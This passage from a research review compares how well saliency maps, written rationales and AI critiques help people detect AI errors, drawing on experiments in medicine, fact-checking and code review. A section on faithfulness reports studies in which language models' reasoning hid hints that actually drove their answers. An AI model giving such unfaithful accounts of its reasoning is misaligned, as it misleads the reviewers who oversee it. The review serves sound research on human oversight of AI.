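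*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) provides more recent but indirect evidence about saliency maps, and it agrees with the older experiments. Participants checked whether software had correctly aligned a 2D image with a 3D one. After weighting for how often the AI is right in practice, their accuracy was 55% on their own, 71% with the AI's verdict, and 68% with the verdict and an explanation. They frequently missed the AI's errors, and they reported more trust when they had explanations.

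### Finding a fault that runs through the model

Saliency maps should be most valuable for finding systematic faults, where a classifier often gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and used the maps to discover that it looked at faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the images of doctors showed men and 93% of the images of nurses showed women. After the researchers balanced the training images, accuracy on a fairer test rose from 82% to 90%.

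The people who read those maps had built the network themselves, and a network obviously shouldn't use hairstyle to identify doctors. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether other people would draw the right conclusion. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

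Testers gave a sound model a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the type of map, and a model that relied on the background 2 or 3. Most said that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The experiment had no group without maps, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed.

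*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines *spurious cues*, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. In one test, a network estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands. The researchers stamped a hospital's tag on the training images of the youngest group, and the network learned to use it. They counted a network as faulty only if it switched its prediction to the youngest group more than 85% of the time when they added the tag to other X-rays.

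When an X-ray had the tag, the maps marked it. Their average similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But a reviewer who suspects nothing might never look at an X-ray with a tag. If one X-ray in fifty has the tag, someone who inspects 20 maps at random has a 67% chance of not seeing it.

Maps of untagged X-rays were some help in principle, because for three of the four mapping methods, the faulty network's maps only weakly resembled those of a sound network, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But a reviewer usually has no second network to compare with. People can make some use of a comparison when they have one. In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 online workers saw finer-grained Grad-CAM maps from two networks that had given the same correct label. On average, they rated the more accurate network as slightly more reliable.

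The maps also caused false alarms. A sound network that did not rely on the tag still produced maps that resembled the ideal tag-only map, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the output changes is a better test, and the researchers used it to confirm which networks were faulty. When the spurious cue was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

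Adebayo and colleagues then repeated the task of recommending a dog classifier with 200 people, and this time some participants had no explanation. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and said nothing to the others. The table gives the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
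|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores state how strongly a concept that someone has named in advance, such as stripes, affects a label.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps were ineffective because people did not reject the faulty model, which is a demanding standard. Without an explanation, people rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one, while with maps they rated it a point lower, whether or not they had been warned. People seem to have noticed from the maps that something was odd, and then settled on the middle of the scale. The median fell below the middle only when people had both a warning and concept scores, and concept scores depend on somebody thinking of the right concept.

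*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues after all. It measures how well explanations separate faulty networks from sound ones. People can still miss that information when an explanation contains it, as happened with the background maps in the 2020 experiment.

### When maps help

Müller's review gives wider context for these results but isn't independent of them, because it includes nearly all the older image experiments. Of its 68 experiments, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Müller found a positive effect in 55% of these, a negative effect in 30% and no effect in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one experiment can have different results under different conditions. The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the experiments included statistical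 tests.

The results depended heavily on the task. Maps usually helped people judge the model only where it was wrong, but helped them classify images only where the model was right. Müller's explanation is that maps expose odd behaviour when people are judging the model and direct them to the relevant features when they are classifying the image.

A change in response bias could produce the same pattern. Someone studying maps to learn a model's weaknesses may become quicker to expect mistakes, which helps on wrong outputs and hurts on correct ones, as in Folke and colleagues' experiment. Someone trying to classify an image may find a well-placed map reassuring and accept more of the model's labels, which has the opposite effect. The review describes this in medicine, where maps helped physicians when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Both explanations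 may be partly right.

The type of fault also matters. In three experiments by Colin and colleagues, people predicted a classifier's output. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a biased cue and when it used a successful strategy for telling similar leaves apart, but not when it confused two similar species of fox. A map can show that a classifier relies on a cue such as snow, but if the classifier uses the fox's face whether its label is right or wrong, the highlighting will be much the same.

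Müller concludes that maps are useful when the reviewer needs to know *where* something is. This explains why they can also teach people to recognise unfamiliar categories. In two publications, learners who saw maps as feedback during training classified more accurately in a later test. But the review found no convincing evidence that maps help people check familiar images one at a time, and in some experiments they slowed people down.

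Several research groups have tried to supply the missing information about *what* the model detected by combining maps with concept scores, or with training images that show the same feature as the highlighted region. In all the experiments of this kind that Müller found, the combination worked better than a map alone. In the church example, a reviewer might see the red patch on the tower beside three lantern rooms from the training images, and notice that the photograph shows no lantern room.

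## What reviewers can detect with written rationales

A written rationale can name what a model detected in a region, whereas a saliency map can only mark the region. Language models produce rationales in three main ways, which differ in how the text relates to the answer.

A model can write the rationale after it has answered. Its input then contains the question, the answer and a request for a justification, so the rationale cannot have influenced the answer. A different model can also write the rationale. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek V3 justify DeepSeek R1's answers.

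A model can also write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. It produces each word from the words before it, so this *reasoning trace* can affect the answer, but other influences on the answer may not appear in the trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the full trace.

Finally, a model can write a *critique*, a list of problems with an existing answer. Because the model is looking for faults, its typical mistake is to object to something correct.

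### How one wrong answer can look

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether explanations from ChatGPT help people check claims. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. This is true, but ChatGPT said it was false, explaining that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx, New York City. These facts support the claim, so even a reader who knows nothing about Hughes can see that ChatGPT's conclusion doesn't follow from them. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

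If ChatGPT had instead written that Hughes died in Washington, readers could easily have looked up the claim and found it false, but nothing in the text would have prompted them to check.

Or suppose it had written that Hughes was born in New York State, became its governor and spent his later career in Washington. These facts are true but, like the rocky coast in the lighthouse example, they do not support the answer.

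### Evidence on faithfulness

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by showing models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their step-by-step reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

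Newer models trained to reason at length before answering have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues included hints about the answers in the questions. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, their reasoning usually didn't mention it. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which correct reasoning was only weakly correlated with correct answers. In some, models reached correct answers through reasoning traces that made no sense to a reader.

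People are unlikely to notice that an explanation is unfaithful by reading it. In a 2024 experiment that Palod and colleagues describe, people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

An unfaithful rationale can still help someone check an answer. If a model chooses (A) because it is biased toward that option and then writes a calculation that leads to (A), the reviewer can check the calculation. If every step is valid, the answer is right, regardless of why the model chose it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for this reason that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer.

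But the calculation would not reveal the habit, so a reviewer who wanted to know when the model is likely to fail, or how to fix it, would learn nothing useful and might form a false theory. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

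### Judging answers with and without text

Si and colleagues had 80 online workers each judge 20 claims, half of them true. ChatGPT, which then ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. Workers who saw its explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claims. Another group saw ten passages from Wikipedia and was right 73% of the time, but took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 minute for those who saw the explanations.

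The overall scores don't show how people did when ChatGPT was wrong. The table counts people as rejecting ChatGPT's answer if they gave the opposite one, even in groups that never saw ChatGPT's answer. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group averages with the usual formulas, and a higher c means people were more inclined to accept ChatGPT's answer.

| Shown with the claim | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
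|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | +0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | +0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | +0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | +0.65 |

People given explanations accepted more wrong answers than people given no help, which Si and colleagues rightly describe as over-reliance. But rejections of right answers fell even more than rejections of wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have made people better at telling the two apart, as well as much more willing to accept answers. The main clue to a wrong answer was self-contradiction, as in the case of Hughes. Self-contradiction accounted for 41% of the reasons people gave when they correctly rejected an explanation. Clinicians have also over-relied on written explanations of X-rays.

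The group with two-sided explanations read one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. They caught many more wrong answers than the group with ordinary explanations, but the two groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′. Removing the verdict mostly took away people's tendency to accept it. They still had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. For example, it defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by making up a third-place all-time ranking, when he was fifth.

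With 16 people in each group and only four or five wrong answers per person, small differences in d′ mean little. A worker who simply accepted every ChatGPT verdict would also have scored 78%, at least as high as any group. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate whenever it is more likely than the person to be right, even if a particular answer is wrong. That is a reasonable standard for making decisions, but someone who follows it by accepting every answer will never detect an error.

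Palod and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a newer model and harder questions. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and few of them could solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
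|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Justification written afterwards | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People with traces accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people with no text, and they accepted more right ones. Their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided explanations. Justifications did lower the hit rate, but by less than 4 points. The paper's main text reports no significance tests, and with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, differences of this size could easily be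 due to chance.

In 83% of cases with a justification and 56.5% with a trace, participants said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model from the one that answered had written the justifications. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56% of answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which tidying it up would remove.

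A much larger recent experiment found a clearer loss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale. For each item, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

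With this help, people were right about 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without it. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, the share that people correctly judged unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

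Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about deceptive AI and 16% in a test about values, which is worse than choosing at random. People didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answer must have looked more convincing. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, and they did not test the rationales separately from the answers. The assistant also had no web search, unlike the version of Sonnet that set the standard on some factual questions.

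### When the explanation is wrong too

In those experiments, wrong answers usually came with bad explanations, so it is hard to tell whether people reacted to the answer or the explanation. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Imperfections of XAI*. They asked 136 people, many of them experienced birdwatchers, to name the species in 12 photographs. After each answer, participants saw an AI's answer and an explanation, and could change their own answer. The AI named half the birds correctly, and its explanations were incorrect for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. One group received explanations as text, and another received three similar photographs. An incorrect text misdescribed the species the AI had named, for example by giving the cerulean warbler a grey head.

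When the AI was wrong, incorrect explanations served as a warning to experts who saw photographs, since pictures of several different species are an obvious sign of an error. Incorrect text had no such effect. Participants may not have noticed the wrong details or thought them important.

Expertise made a large difference. Non-experts in the text group named 6% of the birds correctly on their own and 46% with the AI, which was right 50% of the time. They evidently adopted most of its answers. They scored 49% when the text was correct and 43% when it was not. Experts in the text group improved from 48% on their own to 57% with the AI, exceeding the AI's own accuracy.

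According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an earlier paper by Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. The two papers share a team and a task, so they are not independent evidence, and Spitzer and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the explanation's correctness on final accuracy in their regression. In a later experiment with written explanations of architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards, when they classified buildings without the AI.

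### Critiques and their false alarms

A written critique points reviewers to a suspected fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their writers had planted. Reviewers who saw up to eight critiques from a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help, and took little extra time.

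The writers of these summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. The valid share was 71% with help and 73% without, but reviewers with help made more objections. They made 0.96 valid objections per summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones instead of 0.23. Invalid objections therefore rose by about 70%, roughly the same proportion by which the hit rate rose. All these summaries contained a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often critiques would lead people to reject a good summary.

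In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Their reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews when the form already contained CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. The assisted reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT produced by itself.

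The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms, but it does little about bugs that CriticGPT missed, and this was mainly how the reviewers contributed. Asking CriticGPT for a longer list would catch more bugs, but McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques also contained more invented problems. They could adjust the balance between bugs caught and problems invented, but didn't know which balance would be best for reviewers.

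CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT responses that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it criticized a response, reviewers who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave such low ratings to only 6% of the responses first called flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT because only the 24% figure is limited to responses it had criticized. That figure also means that about three quarters of its critiques did not reveal a serious problem.

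Current models are far more capable than these critics and may report fewer nonexistent bugs. Reviewers would still have to decide which objections to believe, and they may check fewer of them as critics improve.

### Does the text make the answer cheaper to verify?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because an explanation lets a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. An ideal case is a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way out of a maze can mean trying every route, but anyone can follow a route drawn by an AI and see whether it goes through a wall. The person accepts the routes that work and solves only the remaining mazes. This can improve results even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

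Whether an explanation lets reviewers check an answer depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. A drawing of the route to one exit shows that someone can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. Even when a valid explanation would confirm an answer, an invalid one may not show that the answer is wrong. If the question is whether the maze has a way out, a route drawn through a wall is invalid, but another route may exist. A reviewer who treats a bad explanation as proof of a wrong answer will therefore raise false alarms.

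Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation gave the same benefit. However, Fok and Weld made the classification themselves from published results, and they counted written rationales as verifiable in some experiments but not in others. A stronger test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, then use those times to predict the results.

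Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, came closer to such a test by varying what an assistant showed. Their AI searched the web to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The study focused on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of people working alone. Ten groups saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Versions with verdicts and confidence scores led to over-reliance.

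This supports Fok and Weld, since a quotation from a reliable source, unlike a verdict, gives the reader something to check. But as people gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the versions that had influenced them most became harmful.

Critiques also fit the theory, because a comment attached to a line of code gives the reviewer one place to look. The results with birdwatchers fit too, since only someone who knows what a cerulean warbler looks like can check a description of it. Si and colleagues' results fit less well. Workers who had both the passages and the explanation had everything they needed to verify ChatGPT's answer, yet they caught fewer of its mistakes than workers with the passages alone (43% against 54%). The two groups had about the same d′, so the passages may have determined how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and the verdict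 may have determined how readily they accepted ChatGPT's answers.

The passages also let reviewers verify answers, but doing so took time. At the rates in Si and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer checking 100 of ChatGPT's answers, 22 of them wrong, would catch about 12 errors with the passages and 8 with the explanations. With the passages, the reviewer would also raise about 6 more false alarms and spend an extra two and a half hours.

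## Saliency maps and written rationales compared in the same experiment

The experiments described so far tested saliency maps and written rationales on different people, with different tasks and models, so they are weak evidence of which format reveals errors better. A few researchers have tested both formats in one experiment, which makes the comparison fairer. The formats still differ in content, though, because a rationale contains claims while a map only marks locations.

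### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

The most detailed comparison is the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. The 85 participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a saliency map, with a written rationale, and with both. For each X-ray, participants answered that the suggested finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right 70% of the time in every condition.

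The study led participants to believe they were working with four different AI models, so that a bad experience with one type of explanation would not affect how they treated the next. In fact, a single classifier gave all the advice. Grad-CAM produced the maps, and a text generator attached to the classifier wrote the rationales. The generator was trained on sentences from radiologists' reports, which describe details such as where a finding is, how severe it is and how certain the radiologist is.

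Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with maps and 7.3 points lower than with both formats. A clinician checking 100 X-rays, 30 of them with wrong advice, would miss about two more errors with text alone than with either alternative.

Such a loss may not show in overall accuracy because about 70% of the advice was right. A gain of about 3.1 points on right advice would cancel a 7.3-point loss on wrong advice (0.7 × 3.1 ≈ 0.3 × 7.3). Participants agreed with the AI more often when its advice came with text (67.3% of the time) than in the other conditions (63.8% on average).

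The differences of 6.2 and 7.3 points compare text with the other explanations rather than with no explanation, so they could mean that text did harm or that the alternatives helped. The one direct sign of harm is that participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with relatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

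Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median of the radiologists' correctness ratings. For wrong advice, the radiologists rated how well the explanation picked out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. This gives four pairings, each with an example from the experiment:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | *Revealing*: the AI suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations help clinicians see the mistake | *Misleading*: the AI suggests bleeding in the lung, and the accurate observations lead clinicians to agree |
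| **Right advice** | *Confusing*: the AI correctly suggests inhaled material, but the poor explanations put clinicians off | *Convincing*: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and clinicians agree, especially when they have text |

Revealing and convincing explanations give the right impression of the advice, and Kayser and colleagues call them *insightful*. Misleading and confusing explanations are *deceptive*. The main differences in accuracy were:

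| Cases | Comparison | Difference | p before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against maps | −6.2 points | < 0.05 |
| Wrong advice | Text against both formats | −7.3 points | < 0.05 |
| Insightful explanations | Both formats against no explanation | +4.3 or +6.3 points | < 0.005 |
| Insightful explanations | Both formats against text | +7.1 points | < 0.005 |
| Insightful explanations | Both formats against maps | +4.5 points | < 0.05 |
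| Deceptive explanations | Maps against no explanation | −4.9 points | < 0.05 |
| Deceptive explanations | Both formats against no explanation | −3.9 points | 0.06 |

The third row has two figures because Kayser and colleagues give the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

With this many comparisons, a few p-values will probably fall below 0.05 by chance. Kayser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Some effects were no longer significant. They single out the gain from combining the formats when the explanations are insightful as an effect that remained significant. The evidence is weaker for the two results on textual explanations of wrong advice, though these are the experiment's best-known finding and the researchers had preregistered their plan.

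The quality of an explanation affected participants less when the explanation was text. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with maps and 5.7 points higher than with both together. Participants seem to have believed the text anyway, which in these cases led them to the right answer. A poor map was more likely to make them doubt the advice. Participants who correctly disagreed with the AI rated maps as more useful when the maps were less correct, but did not show this pattern for text.

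A reviewer can't know in advance whether an explanation is insightful or deceptive, so the value of combining the formats depends on how common each kind is. If a share q of the explanations is insightful, the average change in accuracy compared with no explanation is roughly

4.3q − 3.9(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 48%, or above 38% if the gain is really 6.3 points. In the original set of cases, explanations of wrong advice tended to be much less correct than explanations of right advice, so insightful explanations may well be the majority in practice. But a better text generator could make matters worse, because if it describes the X-ray accurately even when the classifier has chosen the wrong finding, some explanations that would have revealed the error will instead mislead.

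### Text and response bias in a tutoring task

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats outside medicine. The 95 participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise connects the student's success to effort, so a plain "good job" isn't enough. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave a verdict on each message, explained it in writing, and highlighted the phrases it classed as good praise. Participants judged 20 messages in each of five conditions, and GPT-4's verdict was right for 16 of the 20.

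The table combines the published averages for the two groups (trained tutors and an online panel) and uses the usual formulas for d′ and c. People who did not see the verdict count as rejecting it if they gave the opposite answer.

| Shown with the message | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 24% | 0.65 | +0.39 |
| Verdict | 29% | 17% | 0.41 | +0.75 |
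| Verdict and highlighting | 28% | 15% | 0.44 | +0.82 |
| Verdict and written reason | 23% | 14% | 0.35 | +0.93 |
| Verdict, highlighting and reason | 22% | 12% | 0.40 | +0.97 |

Written reasons mainly made people more inclined to accept GPT-4's verdict, and hardly affected how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. This is consistent with the significance tests by Chen and colleagues, in which text increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance (p = 0.004 for each), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, which was between 72% and 75% with GPT-4's help, lower than the 80% a participant would have scored by accepting every verdict.

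The condition without a verdict has the highest d′ in the table. People may have judged the messages more independently when they did not know GPT-4's verdict. With only four wrong verdicts per person in each condition, small differences in d′ mean little, but a drop from 0.65 to about 0.4 is harder to dismiss.

Showing highlighting alongside the written explanation did not reduce over-reliance. People accepted 78% of wrong verdicts with both formats and 77% with the written explanation alone, whereas the clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study caught more errors when a map accompanied the text. One possible reason is that a map of an X-ray directs clinicians to evidence they might otherwise overlook, while there is little to overlook in a message of a sentence or two.

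The highlighting also had the unusual weakness of marking only phrases that counted as good praise. Three of the four wrong verdicts in each condition classed an effective message as ineffective, and GPT-4 presumably had little to highlight in those messages. GPT-4 marked the phrases as part of its answer rather than through a calculation like Grad-CAM's, so the result may not apply to saliency maps in general.

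The trained tutors were more sceptical than the online participants, but written reasons narrowed the gap. When shown only the verdict, tutors accepted 66% of wrong verdicts and online participants accepted 76%, a significant difference. When also shown written reasons, tutors accepted 75% and online participants 80%, and the difference was no longer significant. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so their training may not explain their scepticism.

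Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did. When the picture and the text were both wrong, both misled people, but when they conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. This suggests that showing both formats helps reviewers by letting them check one against the other. The benefit should be greatest when the two come from separate processes, because a model that produces both from the same mistaken judgement may make them agree.

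Another comparison is reported too inconsistently to support either format. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of help with diabetes meal planning on 108 people. Eighteen received written explanations, and another 18 received a picture of what the AI had attended to. According to the paper's summary, written explanations improved decisions, but in the detailed results the improvement was significant with pictures (p = 0.018) and apparently not with text (p = 0.673).

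### Time and preference

Kayser and colleagues' participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Each increase was significant except the one from text to both. Over 100 X-rays, maps would add about 6 minutes, text about 11, and both about 30 seconds more than text alone. Participants spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, so they do not seem to have stopped to examine the faults.

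Highlighting did not have this speed advantage in the tutoring experiment. Participants took about 6 seconds per message with the verdict alone, and 11 or 12 seconds with highlighting, a written reason or both. Someone who sees highlighted words still has to read them and work out why they matter, which may take as long as reading a written reason.

The clinicians ranked text best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and maps at 3.11. They also estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose an interface by asking its doctors would therefore probably choose text over maps, even though the clinicians missed more errors with text. Their impressions were still somewhat informative, because they found explanations more useful on the X-rays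 where they went on to judge the advice correctly.

Preference and performance have also differed in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021), participants estimating how long news articles took to read preferred graphical explanations but performed better with text, according to *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022).

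Kayser and colleagues found no sign that pictures made people more certain. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants called a finding "definitely" rather than "maybe" present. This is somewhat reassuring, given that pictures raised certainty much more than accuracy in the problem-solving experiments. However, participants could not express degrees of certainty when they rejected a finding, and the researchers' model of certainty fitted the data poorly.

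### Checking answers against a passage

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared explanations by people and machines for answers to questions about short passages. Anyone can check such an answer by reading the passage, whereas catching an error about an X-ray takes medical knowledge. The researchers first collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who answered the questions and either highlighted the relevant words or wrote why their answer was correct. Then 136 other people each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, with the passage in view. These participants believed that an AI had produced everything they saw.

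One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI, an older language model called BERT, answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". According to the passage, he was posthumously declared the dynasty's founder, but the correct answer was "Khagan". The saliency map highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which match the question and make the wrong answer look well supported.

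Pafla and colleagues used different questions for highlighting and for text, so each format needs its own comparison with people who had no explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy without explanation, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine highlighting, integrated gradients | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Machine highlighting, conservative LRP | 72.5% | 79.2% |
| Highlighting by people | 71.9% | 79.2% |
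| Highlighting of the AI's answer | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Written explanation by people | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| Written explanation by ChatGPT | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Text copied or paraphrased from the passage | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Integrated gradients and conservative LRP are two ways of calculating how much each word influenced the answer.

Unaided readers did better than five of the seven groups with explanations. But each group had only about 15 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28 for highlighting and 0.33 for text). The experiment showed no benefit from either format, but it was too small to rule out a benefit.

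Across all groups, people rejected 52% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. That is several times higher than in the tutoring task, probably because the passage on the screen contained everything needed to check the answer. People still had a strong tendency to accept answers, with a c of about +0.8.

Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (r = −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (r = −0.38). Participants rated human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but the group with integrated gradients had the highest accuracy in the experiment and took longer than the group with human highlighting. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people who got little help from the explanation went back to the passage, while helpful-looking explanations of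 wrong answers discouraged checking.

This is plausible, and it fits the finding that people judged the correctness of DeepSeek R1's answers more accurately when they found its reasoning trace unhelpful. But that finding is a correlation, and half the answers were wrong, which favoured distrustful people.

Pafla and colleagues also noticed a bias in themselves. When they looked at machine highlighting before the experiment, they thought it was good if it marked the words they would have chosen, and felt disappointed if it didn't. A saliency map can mark those words even when the model's answer is wrong, as in the Genghis Khan example.

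### Finding faults that run through a model

Showing both formats together may be better suited to tasks other than reviewing single outputs. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to find what was wrong with a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted faults in its training images. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the classifier learned to rely on cacti. The pine grosbeaks in the training set were mostly red males, so it had trouble recognising the yellow females.

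The practitioners had an hour to use an interface that offered saliency maps and textual explanations. For the textual explanations, crowd workers had named what the maps highlighted, such as "cactus" or "wing", and software had counted how often each feature occurred with each species. Practitioners could look at individual maps or read a list showing, for example, in what share of its gila woodpecker predictions the classifier used a cactus.

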